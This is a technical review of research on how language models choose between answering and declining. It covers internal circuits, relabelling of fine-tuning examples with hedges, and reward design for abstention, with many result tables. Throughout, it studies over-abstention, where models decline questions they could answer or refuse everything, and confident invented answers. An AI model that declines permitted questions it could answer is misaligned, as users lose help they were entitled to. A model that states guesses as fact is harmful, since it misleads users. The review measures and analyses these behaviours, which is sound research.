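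The researchers divide the circuit into components that promote answering and components that promote declining, but these labels don't always match what the components do. In one of their worked examples, a "declining" component adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones, which pushes toward answering in both cases. When they removed the "answering" components, decisions switched from declining to answering (31.7%) far more often than from answering to declining (3.4%). The running totals are better evidence for the order of events because they don't rely on this division.

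Strengthening the "declining" components up to threefold reduced wrongly attempted answers from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised wrongly declined questions from 32.0% to 41.5%. A small classifier that used the circuit's separate contributions did better. It improved the accuracy of the decision to answer or decline by 12.2 points, which shows that the models contained useful information that their decisions did not fully reflect.

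### Which response is the default?

Both accounts could be true of the same model, because they use different starting points. In Haiku, declining is the default in the sense that the "can't answer" features are active unless recognition suppresses them. In the ten open models, answering comes before declining in the order of the layers. Even in the Batkin example, features for sports made Haiku more likely to name a sport, but the "can't answer" features outweighed them.

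The type of question also matters. Nguyen and colleagues used questions that nobody can answer, such as those about unsolved problems, and questions whose accompanying text lacks the answer or part of the evidence. They did not ask about obscure people. The table shows whether two of their models tended to answer or decline the questions in each set.

| Question set | Llama 3.1 8B: unanswerable, leans to answer | Llama 3.1 8B: answerable, leans to decline | Gemma 3 4B: unanswerable, leans to answer | Gemma 3 4B: answerable, leans to decline |
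|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions nobody can answer (KUQ) | 35% | 29% | 53% | 12% |
| Answer missing from the passage (SQuAD 2.0) | 26% | 34% | 60% | 17% |
| A supporting document removed (MuSiQue) | 2% | 74% | 10% | 45% |

On the third set, Llama leaned toward declining almost every unanswerable question and most of the answerable ones. Those results alone would suggest that it declines by default. Across all three sets, the ten models leaned toward declining 29% of answerable questions, about as often as they leaned toward answering unanswerable ones.

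Different detectors may feed a partly shared mechanism for declining. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) compared pairs of questions that differed only in what should make a model decline: an ambiguous wording, an invented entity or a harmful request. In Qwen3-4B, they found a direction for each reason, and adding or subtracting one direction also affected how often the model declined for the other reasons.

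An unfamiliar name could trigger such a mechanism early, since the signal is available once the model has processed the name. Detecting that a passage lacks the answer requires comparing the passage with the question, which may take more layers. This difference could explain some of the late correction, but nobody has tested it by applying the same circuit analysis to both kinds of question.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) gives a clearer case of answering by default. Qwen3-1.7B declined 147 of 784 factual questions, all of them about things that happened after its training data ended. Nearly all such questions named a year. The model declined none of the 153 obscure questions about earlier matters, and it got about two-thirds of them wrong. It seems to have learned to decline questions that look recent rather than questions whose answers it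 doesn't know.

Kazei could predict a refusal from the model's state before it generated the first token, but found no single feature for invented answers. This suggests that the model attempts an answer unless something triggers a refusal. Pushing the state toward refusal made every response begin like a refusal, but only about a third actually refused, and the rest reverted to answering.

Fine-tuning could also explain the differences between models. The developers of Llama 3 tested the model's knowledge and trained it to decline questions it had answered confidently but wrongly. Kazei notes that the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such stage, although Ferrando and colleagues quote a statement in the Gemma 2 report that the model's training data included examples encouraging refusals. But in the commit-abstain tests, Llama 3.2 3B leaned toward answering 32% of unanswerable questions,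 slightly more than the average model. Those questions differ from the factual ones used in Llama's training, so the comparison doesn't show whether fine-tuning explains the differences.

### Why some relations invite invented answers

Models also decline some kinds of questions about unknown things more often than others. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked four chat models about invented companies, stars, landmarks and other entities. They used 200 questions for each of 15 relations, such as a company's chief executive or a star's constellation. Since the entities were made up, any specific answer counted as a hallucination.

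The researchers wanted to know whether this depends on how a model gets from a subject to an answer. For each relation, they took real pairs, such as a star and its constellation, and fitted the formula

ô = Ws + b

Here s is the model's representation of the subject, ô is the predicted representation of the answer, and the matrix W and vector b are the same for every pair. They scored the relation's *linearity* by how much closer ô was than s, in direction, to the true answer, on pairs they had not used for fitting.

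The more linear a relation was, the more often the models invented an answer, with a correlation across relations of 0.58 to 0.84, depending on the model. The relation between a landmark and its country had a linearity of 0.94, and one model placed the invented "Tedoso Hall" in the United States. The relation between a company and its chief executive had a linearity of 0.62. Models tended to decline such questions more often, although one named "Golan Vekstein" as head of the invented "Dalete Systems".

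Lu and colleagues suggest that a linear relation gives the model an easy way to produce a plausible answer for any subject, even one it knows nothing about. In the formula, an unknown name might contribute little through W, leaving the result close to b, which could represent a default answer for that type of question.

The correlation does not show that models use this formula when they answer. Linear relations may also have fewer likely answers. A landmark's country is easier to guess than a chief executive's name because the number of countries is limited and a few of them account for many landmarks. Linearity still helped predict hallucination after the study adjusted for such differences, but the study could not fully separate the two explanations. On questions about real entities, the models' answers were also more accurate for linear relations, so a simple rule to decline questions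 about linear relations more often would lose many correct answers.

### Do the labels determine what recognition triggers?

Neither the circuit studies nor the study of linear relations varied the labels on unfamiliar fine-tuning examples. The researchers examined already trained models, so their results show how familiarity can affect a response but not whether fine-tuning labels determined which response familiarity triggers.

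Cheang and colleagues came closest. They fine-tuned two versions of Llama 3 8B, each on 1,000 questions the model had answered correctly and 1,000 it had answered wrongly. They kept the original answers to the first set and replaced those to the second with refusals. The model's wrong answers were unassociated for one version and associated for the other. The table shows how often each version declined new questions.

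| Questions relabelled with refusals | Declined, unassociated | Declined, associated | Declined, previously correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassociated | 82% | 28% | 29.5% |
| Associated | 23.5% | 33% | not stated |

The first version learned to decline questions about names it hardly knew, but it declined associated questions no more often than questions it had previously answered correctly. The second version barely learned to decline either kind. We would expect these results if fine-tuning can attach a default response only to questions that the model can distinguish internally. The unfamiliarity score does not separate the two kinds of question, but the model treated them differently.

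The researchers did not compare different responses to the same unfamiliar questions or look inside the fine-tuned models, so it is unknown whether the labels change the recognition signal or only the response connected to it.

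## Relabelling unfamiliar examples so that the default is a hedge

Developers can train a model to hedge on unfamiliar questions by labelling unfamiliar training examples with a response such as "I don't know". They do not need to know which part of the network produces this effect. The model loses some correct answers as a result, because no known score perfectly separates the questions it can answer from the rest.

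### The procedure

Published methods differ in detail but follow roughly the same steps:

1. Put every training question to the base model and score how well, or how confidently, it answers.
2. Choose a cut on the score.
3. Replace the target of each question below the cut with a hedge.
4. Keep an answer as the target for the other questions.
5. Fine-tune the model on the combined set.
6. Test the model on new questions and plot its error rate against its coverage, the share of questions it answers.

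The score can measure correctness, which requires an answer key, or the model's confidence. A single answer per question gives a noisy score. If the base model gets a question right in 60% of its samples, a developer who draws one sample has a 40% chance of labelling that question "I don't know". If the developer draws ten samples and uses that label only when fewer than five are correct, the chance falls to about 17%. The scores also apply to only one model, so developers have to repeat the scoring for each new one. *KARL* (2026), which teaches abstention through rewards instead, counts this as a weakness of relabelling.

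A higher cutoff turns more partly known questions into hedges, so the model answers fewer questions and makes fewer mistakes. Increasing the share of "I don't know" labels can have a similar effect. Suppose a question produces an internal signal that is twice as common among training questions with answers as among those labelled "I don't know". If the training set has equal numbers of both, the best prediction gives "I don't know" a probability of 1/(1 + 2), or 33%. If it has four "I don't know" labels for every answer, the probability rises to 4/(4 + 2), or 67%, and a model that always picks the more likely response will decline to answer.

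In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) kept the training set at 20,000 questions and varied the share whose target was an answer. As that share rose, the fine-tuned model gave more correct answers and more wrong ones.

Which questions keep their answers also matters. *GRAIT* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of choosing them when fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on exam questions from MMLU.

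| Questions that kept their answers | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the base model knew best | 50.4% | 6.9% | 42.7% |
| A random selection of known questions | 61.4% | 20.5% | 18.1% |
| The known questions it knew least well | 64.0% | 25.3% | 10.7% |

The researchers suspect that weakly known questions look much like the relabelled ones to the model. Training then gives similar questions opposite targets, so the model learns less about when to decline.

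The last step of the procedure is necessary because an error rate alone can be misleading. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions and gets 24 wrong, or 30% of its answers. Another answers 40 and gets 8 wrong, or 20%. The second model has the lower error rate, but the first might do better than the second if it answered only the 40 questions it was most certain about. A risk–coverage curve makes the comparison fair by showing a model's error rate at every level of coverage, the share of questions it answers. The area under the curve summarises it in one number, and a smaller area is better.

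### R-Tuning and the "unsure" label

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early form of the method. Its main version kept the true answer to every training question, then added a prompt about whether the model was sure. This was followed by "I am sure" if the base model had answered the question correctly and "I am unsure" if it had not.

A model trained on these targets is predicted to respond, when it does not know, with an invented answer followed by "I am unsure". The unfamiliar examples still contain individual facts to memorise, and later experiments linked memorising such facts to the loss of known ones. Zhang and colleagues went through the data only once, which would limit this loss.

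They also tried replacing the answer to each unfamiliar question with one of 16 expressions such as "It is not known". They tested this on ParaRel, a set of factual questions about things like a person's citizenship or birthplace. After ordinary fine-tuning, LLaMA 13B answered 66.5% of the questions correctly. The model fine-tuned on the relabelled data answered only 44% of the questions and got 87.1% of those right, which is about 38% of the whole set.

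The questions it answered were also easier. The original model got 78.5% of them right, compared with 41.5% of the full set. Much of the improvement therefore came from declining harder questions rather than from added knowledge, as it should with relabelling.

Another variant marked questions without using an answer key. The researchers asked the base model each question ten times, calculated the entropy of its answers, and added "I am unsure" to the half whose answers varied most. They then measured how well each fine-tuned model's confidence ranked correct answers above wrong ones. This variant beat the main version in 8 of 12 comparisons across models and test sets.

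### Different targets on the same questions

Asaria and colleagues compared relabelling by correctness with relabelling by confidence in six chat models: Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, and Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion. They trained the models on 700 questions and tested them on another 700. Each set had 300 questions from TriviaQA and 400 from PopQA, which covers popular and obscure subjects. No subject appeared in both sets.

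The researchers fine-tuned each model with LoRA in four ways:

- *Ordinary fine-tuning:* The target was always the model's own original answer.
- *Relabelling by correctness:* The target was "I'm not sure" where the original answer was wrong, and the original answer elsewhere.
- *Relabelling by confidence:* The target was "I'm not sure" where the model was least confident in its own answer, and the original answer elsewhere.
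- *Up-weighting:* The target was always an answer, but questions with low confidence counted more in the loss.

A separate model, Gemma 2 27B, judged the test answers. The table shows the share of each model's answers that were wrong, excluding questions it declined to answer. The last column shows correct answers per 100 questions before and after relabelling by confidence, assuming the original models answered every question.

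| Model | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | Relabelled by correctness | Relabelled by confidence | Coverage, by confidence | Correct per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 70.7% | 74.0% | 40.0% | 38.5% | 19% | 29 → 12 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4% | 55.3% | 21.1% | 17.1% | 28% | 41 → 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.5% | 46.1% | 14.9% | 16.4% | 38% | 56 → 32 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 75.9% | 75.0% | 31.6% | 28.6% | 8% | 24 → 6 |
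| Qwen3 4B | 66.0% | 66.1% | 21.8% | 18.5% | 9% | 34 → 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.9% | 58.0% | 20.8% | 17.9% | 19% | 42 → 16 |

Ordinary fine-tuning changed the error rates little, while both kinds of relabelling reduced them greatly. But the relabelled models answered far fewer questions. After relabelling, Llama 3.1 8B answered about 266 of the 700 test questions (38%), 222 correctly and 44 incorrectly. The original model would have given about 389 correct answers and 311 wrong ones. Relabelling removed 86% of the mistakes and 43% of the correct answers, whereas declining at random would have removed equal shares of both. Qwen3 4B lost nearly four-fifths of its correct answers after relabelling.

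Asaria and colleagues found no detectable difference between relabelling by confidence and relabelling by correctness. They adjusted the confidence threshold so that both versions of a model answered a similar share of questions, but the shares matched only loosely for the smaller Qwen models. These models answered only 8% and 9% of questions when relabelled by confidence, while every model relabelled by correctness answered at least about 15%. A model that answers fewer questions can more easily keep its error rate low. The error rate of 18.5% for Qwen3 4B also comes from only about 63 answers. Confidence is therefore a promising substitute for an answer key, but the results don't show that the two are equally good.

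The up-weighted models made mistakes about as often as the originals and still answered nearly every question. The researchers concluded that relabelling works by matching the models' answers to their confidence, rather than by making them memorise hard facts. The test used only 250 questions, with answers marked by text matching. Memorised answers could hardly have helped anyway, because the test questions covered different subjects.

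The test is more useful as evidence about the targets. Multiplying all the losses on the unfamiliar examples by the same number doesn't change P_unf, the fixed guess that minimises their total. So giving these examples more weight shouldn't change the default as long as their targets are still answers, which matches the result.

### Confident mistakes

Relabelling by confidence does not assign a hedge to questions that a model answers wrongly with high confidence. The targets for these questions are still the model's own wrong answers, so fine-tuning trains the model to repeat them.

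Asaria and colleagues report that such answers made up 36% of all items. They don't specify the cut, but it must have been looser than those in the table, where wrong answers make up at most about 7% of all questions. With a strict cut, the model avoids many confident mistakes but also declines many questions it could have answered.

Relabelling by correctness uses an answer key to find confident mistakes and replaces their targets with hedges, but it brought no clear benefit here. One possible reason is that the model represents these questions internally much like ones it knows the answers to, as Cheang and colleagues found for Llama 3's wrong answers about well-recognised people.

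### Refusal, stated uncertainty or a shorter answer

A hedge can also be an answer with a warning or an answer that leaves out doubtful details. Using each kind of hedge as the label for unfamiliar examples should produce a different default.

| Target | Example on an unfamiliar question | Expected effect on later answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I'm not sure." | The user gets neither a false answer nor any partial knowledge. |
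| Stated uncertainty | "Journalist. I am unsure." | The user gets a guess with a warning. |
| Shorter answer | A biography without the doubtful dates and employers | The user gets fewer claims, and more of them are true. |

In *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) studied the last two for longer responses. Their starting point is that ordinary fine-tuning can make answers more informative but less truthful, because the targets contain little-known facts that pretraining covered poorly.

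The UNIT method has two forms. One removes unfamiliar claims from the training responses. The other keeps them and trains the model to state at the end of its response what it is uncertain about. Removing claims made the models more truthful but less helpful, while adding the closing statement kept more of the information.

Suppose a model writes a biography with ten claims, seven of them true, and is unsure about five, including the three false ones. If it leaves out those five, every remaining claim is true, but only five of the seven true claims remain. If it keeps them and lists them as uncertain, the reader gets all seven true claims, along with three false ones that are listed as uncertain.

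A warning helps only if it covers the right claims and the user reads it. A shorter answer that omits uncertain claims protects a user who would ignore a warning, but it can hide the model's uncertainty. Someone reading a biography with no date of birth can't tell whether the model was unsure of the date or left it out for another reason. Shorter training targets also take more work to prepare, because developers have to judge each claim in a long text separately.

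One-word answers can rarely be shortened, so the choice is usually between refusing and guessing with a warning. Refusal suits cases where a wrong guess does harm, while a guess with a warning is more useful to someone who can check it.

### Declining questions the model could have answered

Over-abstention is the main drawback of using refusals as targets. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, report that relabelling by correctness reduced the share of TriviaQA questions a model answered correctly from 45.1% to 28.6%, a loss of more than a third. They propose two causes.

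*Static conflict* occurs when similar questions have opposite targets. For each relabelled question, the researchers looked for one that had kept its answer and whose internal representation was nearly identical (cosine similarity above 0.97, where 1 means the same direction). They found many such pairs. To reduce the conflict, they kept answers only for the known questions with the most consistent responses and relabelled only the unknown questions with the least consistent responses.

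*Dynamic conflict* occurs when a model gets better at a question during fine-tuning while its target is still "I don't know". The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B only on the MMLU questions it knew best, then tested it on those where it had originally given the correct letter a probability below 50%. That probability rose for up to 69% of them. On TriviaQA, the share was only 12–23%. Any increase counted as an improvement, so the model may still have been unable to answer many of these questions. The researchers left improving questions out of the set to be relabelled.

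The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B with both filters.

| Version | MMLU: correct | MMLU: wrong | TriviaQA: correct | TriviaQA: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.8% | 33.1% | 66.8% | 33.2% |
| Relabelled by correctness | 63.9% | 21.6% | 45.4% | 13.2% |
| Relabelled with both filters | 53.3% | 9.6% | 43.5% | 10.9% |

The filters reduced mistakes, but they also reduced correct answers. Zhu and colleagues count this as an improvement because of how their score combines the two:

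S = C − W × (C₀/W₀)

C and W are the shares of questions the fine-tuned model answers correctly and wrongly, and C₀ and W₀ are the same shares for the original model. A model that declines at random keeps the original ratio of correct to wrong answers, so it scores zero. On TriviaQA, C₀/W₀ is about 2, so each wrong answer cancels about two correct ones. The score is 18.8 without the filters and 21.5 with them.

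So the weight on mistakes depends on how good the original model was, not on how much harm a mistake does. On MMLU, the filters removed 12 points of wrong answers and 10.6 points of correct ones. They are worth using there only if avoiding one wrong answer is worth more than keeping about 0.9 correct ones.

*GRAIT*, a later study by the same lead author, chooses examples by their gradients, the weight changes that each example would cause in training. It selects the relabelled examples that do most to make the model decline unknown questions, then emphasizes those that least affect its answers to known questions. On TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B trained on examples relabelled by correctness gave 56.6% correct and 28.3% wrong answers. With GRAIT, it gave 55.3% correct and 18.3% wrong answers.

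Even so, the examples that pushed the model hardest to decline unknown questions also tended to push it to decline known ones, with a correlation of 0.89 on MMLU. The researchers conclude that selecting examples can reduce over-abstention but not eliminate it.

An and colleagues excluded questions from the training set if it was unclear whether the model knew the answer. To find these questions, they trained a linear classifier on the model's internal states to predict whether the model would answer correctly. With weights w and bias b, the classifier bases its prediction for a state x on the sign of w·x + b, and the state's distance from the decision boundary is |w·x + b|/‖w‖. The classifier did little better than chance near the boundary, so they kept only the 25% of questions whose states were farthest from it.

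The evaluation score combines how well a model answers known questions with how well it declines unknown ones. Qwen3 8B scored 77.6 on TriviaQA when trained on the farthest questions and 73.2 when trained on the nearest. Ordinary relabelling scored 75.0. A simpler filter, which kept only questions the model answered correctly in all ten samples or in none, scored 76.2, achieving nearly half of the improvement over ordinary relabelling without a classifier.

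Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and the order of the two kinds of refusal training can matter. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), teaching a model to refuse harmful requests first and questions it can't answer second substantially reduced its general ability and factual accuracy, while the reverse order preserved both.

### Whether the hedge transfers

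The hedge should carry over to new questions that the model treats like the relabelled ones. Zhang and colleagues checked this by relabelling questions from half of ParaRel's subject areas and testing on the other half. With this training, LLaMA 13B answered 30% of the new questions and got 76% of those right, while a version with ordinary fine-tuning answered all of them and got 42% right.

Their main version also declined 87–99% of questions from three unanswerable sets, including questions about invented creatures, while ordinary fine-tuned models declined 1–35%. But a model that declined every question would score 100%, so these results don't show how often the model declines questions it could answer.

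Transfer to Natural Questions, a set of queries that people typed into a search engine, was less reliable. *GRAIT* reports that Llama 3 8B, trained on TriviaQA questions relabelled by correctness, declined about 15% of new TriviaQA questions but none of the Natural Questions, and got 75% of those wrong. A 2024 study by Zhu and colleagues used the same base model and a similar method but updated all the weights instead of using LoRA, and its model declined 57% of Natural Questions. The update method may therefore affect transfer, although the training also differed in other ways.

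In both studies, the original Llama 3 8B, told to say "I don't know" when it did not know, scored better on Natural Questions than any fine-tuned version. It scored 5.0, compared with −4.4 for GRAIT and 0.4 for the earlier method with filters.

A learned hedge can also depend on the wording of the prompt. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers removed this instruction from all the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. It had apparently learned to hedge when it saw the instruction, rather than when it lacked an answer. The researchers recommend including the instruction in the prompt of every deployed system.

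Further training can also undo the hedge. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier evidence that fine-tuning can weaken a model's ability to abstain. This would be expected if the new data paired unfamiliar questions with ordinary answers, because those labels would train the model to guess by default again.

### Abstentions that contain false claims

A model can decline a question and still add something false. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, tested models on more than 60,000 plausible terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry", that did not appear in a very large text corpus. They tested the models as released, without first fine-tuning them on relabelled examples.

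The researchers read 64 responses in which models had abstained. In 23 of them, the model went on to make specific claims about related topics, and 11 of those 23, or 17.2% of all 64, contained something false or non-existent. With so few responses, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 28%.

A short, fixed target such as "I'm not sure" should limit this problem because it trains the model to stop there. Longer hedges that offer related information are more useful to a reader but give the model more chances to invent something.

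Jung and Gonen also found signs that the models that did best on invented concepts abstain too often. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B failed to abstain in only 7.3% and 9.1% of cases, compared with 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B, but they also tended to decline more questions about common, real concepts.

Some responses both decline and answer the question. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. Supervised fine-tuning, and a related method that also trains on rejected responses, raised refusal rates to 84–95% in one test condition, but some of the refusals also gave an answer. A simple count of refusals can miss this. An and colleagues, for example, counted any response containing "I don't know" as an abstention, so a response that said this and then guessed would count as one.

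## Reinforcement learning: the reward function sets the default

Relabelling gives the model a target response for each unfamiliar question. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own responses instead, so the default depends on which response scores best when the model does not know the answer. A designer can change the default by adjusting only the reward for abstaining.

### When abstaining pays

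In reinforcement learning, P_unf is the response distribution with the highest average reward over the unfamiliar training examples. Kang and colleagues gave a reward of +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being right, it earns on average

2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3

Let r be the reward for abstaining. Answering pays when 5p − 3 is greater than r, or

p > (r + 3)/5

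The researchers compared two values of r. With r = −3, the threshold is zero, so the model should answer whenever it has any chance of being right. With r = 0, it should answer only when its chance of being right is above 60%.

A blind guess among four equally common options is right a quarter of the time, so its expected reward is 5 × 0.25 − 3 = −1.75. That is higher than the −3 for abstaining under the first reward function but lower than the 0 for abstaining under the second. P_unf is therefore a guess under the first and an abstention under the second. The reward-predicting image classifier abstained on noisy photographs for the same reason.

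This default is either always to abstain or always to guess, whereas supervised fine-tuning can produce a mixture of the two. A mixed strategy's average reward is the weighted average of its parts, so mixing never beats the best single response. With r = 0, abstaining 90% of the time and guessing otherwise earns −0.175 on average, which is worse than always abstaining. The formula doesn't determine which response the model gives when several earn the same reward. For example, always choosing B earns −1.75, the same as choosing a letter at random.

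On open questions, the first reward function gives blind guessing and abstaining almost the same reward. If a blind guess is right once in 1,000 attempts, it earns −2.995 on average, against −3 for abstaining. That gap is 0.005, compared with 1.25 on a four-way question. The gap is wider when the model has partial knowledge: guessing earns about −0.92 on average on a question the model gets right in 5 of 12 samples, which still counts as unfamiliar.

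### Two rewards, two defaults

Kang and colleagues tested both rewards on MMLU, with a fifth option, E, for abstaining, and on TriviaQA, where the model could say "I don't know". They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that samples responses, compares each response's reward with an estimate of the average reward, and adjusts the model's weights in small steps.

On familiar questions, the models favoured the correct answer under either reward. As questions became less familiar, the models trained with r = −3 guessed more often and those trained with r = 0 abstained more often. The paper again reports these results only as plots.

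Before the reinforcement learning, the researchers used supervised fine-tuning to teach the models to abstain, by choosing E on 50% of MMLU questions and saying "I don't know" on 40% of TriviaQA questions. This step matters because PPO learns only from responses the model produces. If a model never abstains, no abstention gets a reward, and training cannot make abstaining more likely, however high r is.

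The appendix does not specify which questions had the abstention labels. If they were the unfamiliar ones, the starting model already had the default that the second reward encourages. But the two rewards are meant to differ only in r, so the difference between the resulting models is still evidence of the reward's effect.

This experiment is less specific than the ones with labels because Kang and colleagues changed r for every question, including familiar ones. With r = −3, abstaining is never better than answering, so a model could learn to stop abstaining altogether. That may explain the guessing on TriviaQA better than the tiny advantage of a blind guess does. A closer counterpart to relabelling would change the reward only on unfamiliar questions.

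### Ordinary rewards favour guessing

Most training and testing uses something like the first reward. Kalai and colleagues compare it to an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Suppose two models know the answers to the same 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets 4 right. The guesser scores 64 and the abstainer 60, even though the guesser gave 36 false answers. Developers who choose models by such scores will tend to choose guessers.

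Training with this kind of reward can make a model abstain less often than it did before. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, used PPO to train four open models on about 40,000 competition maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. They tested the models on problems that lacked necessary information. Every prompt invited the model to say "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of one set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards.

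Models trained to reason at length before answering show a similar loss. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively, including questions with false premises or missing details. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the chat models they were built from. They often invented the missing information and gave a firm answer even when they had expressed doubt in their written reasoning. Letting them reason for longer generally made the problem worse.

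Those two models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, were trained by supervised fine-tuning on reasoning that other models had written, so their results provide little direct evidence about rewards. If that reasoning nearly always ended in an answer, the labels alone could have made answering the default. Tülu 3, a series of open models, is a better test of rewards because its developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the last stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, reduced abstention.

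Two other papers support the link with reasoning training. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) also compares reasoning models with their instruction-tuned versions and attributes the difference in abstention to the reasoning training. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem has a solution, but often fail to abstain when it has none. Similarly, a model may detect that a name is unfamiliar and still answer.

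Some of the new false answers from these models come from faulty reasoning rather than a default of guessing. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) found that six groups of models hallucinated more after reinforcement learning or training on long reasoning. They read 200 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 was wrong and DeepSeek-V3, a model without the same large-scale reasoning training, was right. Most of the errors came from faulty reasoning steps, so a model that was better at abstaining would avoid them only if it could tell that its reasoning had gone wrong.

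Li and Ng also show why a reward of 1 or 0 may never correct a confident mistake. If the model always gives the same wrong answer, every sample gets a reward of 0 and training has no correct answer to reinforce. Similarly, training cannot reinforce abstention if the model never abstains.

### Changing the reward only where the model lacks an answer

Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions. Another model, o3-mini, had made these versions by deleting key information or making it ambiguous, among other changes. Only "I don't know" earned the reward of 1 on these problems. The rules for the remaining problems stayed the same. The table shows the effect.

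| Model | Refused, unanswerable word problems | Refused, unanswerable factual questions | Correct, ordinary maths (MATH-500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 70% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 72% → 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 43% → 40% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 70% → 70% |

Three of the four models changed their default almost completely. The smallest one needed more examples, and its refusal rate rose to about 90% when 30% of the problems were unanswerable. Losses were larger on other maths tests than on MATH-500, reaching up to 10 points.

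Under these rewards, a model should refuse when the chance that the problem has no answer exceeds the chance that its own answer is right, so the share of unanswerable problems affects how often it should refuse. If 10% of problems are unanswerable and the model can't tell which, it should refuse only those it would solve less than about 11% of the time if they were answerable. If half are unanswerable, it should refuse them all. As the share rises, the model therefore becomes more likely to refuse any problem it can't clearly classify. Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on ordinary problems fell from about 55% with no unanswerable problems to 45% when they made up half the set.

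The factual questions in the table, such as where all aliens live, have no answer. The study did not include answerable factual questions, so a model that refused every factual question would have looked perfect. Missing information in a maths problem also differs from a missing fact about an obscure person, because a reader can spot the gap by reading the problem.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared reward functions in a setting closer to that of unfamiliar facts. They sampled 256 answers to each training question from Llama 3.1 8B and marked the question as unknown if none was correct. Their basic reward gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including abstention. A second version differed only on unknown questions, where it gave +1 for abstaining and −1 for any other response.

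On CRAG, a set of factual questions that the models answered using retrieved documents, the model trained with the basic reward abstained on only 0.2% of test questions. With the second version, it abstained on 11.4%, while wrong answers fell from 39.5% to 30.6% and correct ones from 60.3% to 58.0%. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps, abstention rose from 0.2% to 24.3%. This is good evidence for the reward version of P_unf, since only the reward for unknown questions changed and the model abstained far more on MuSiQue, the harder test.

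### Raising and lowering the abstention reward

Marking unknown questions in advance takes extra work, and the marks go out of date as the model learns. A simpler scheme gives every abstention the same reward, r. If a correct answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when p, the probability of being correct, is greater than (r + 1)/2.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) trained two small models at four values of r. The questions came from MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical entrance exam questions, and the researchers added "I don't know" as a fifth option. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several responses to each question and favours those that score above the group's average.

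| Abstention reward | Answering pays above | Granite 3.3 2B: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen3 4B: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

The abstention reward clearly changed both models' behavior, even though the test used only about 100 questions. But Granite went from answering every question to answering none.

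Wei and colleagues found a much smoother change when they varied r for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG. The first row of the next table is their basic reward, which gives an abstention the same score as a mistake.

| Abstention reward | Answering pays above | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy of the answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 60% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 68% |
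| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 74% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 76% |

Raising r from −1 to 0 halved the wrong answers and reduced correct answers by less than 4 points. The next increase removed more correct answers (6.1 points) than wrong ones (3.6 points).

The reward had no such effect when the model almost never abstained before training. Jha and colleagues trained Granite on open-ended maths problems, where it initially said "I don't know" in 0.03% of its responses. With eight samples per question, the model would abstain at least once on only about one question in 400. After reinforcement learning with r = −0.25, it got 66% of the problems right, up from 46%, and never abstained.

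The researchers tried two supervised warm-ups to solve this. One labelled a random 30% of training questions "I don't know", and the other gave that label to the questions Granite had got wrong, as in R-Tuning. With r = −0.5, the models then abstained on 39% and 44% of the maths problems. But of the problems they still answered, they got only 57% and 39% right, below the 66% from reinforcement learning alone.

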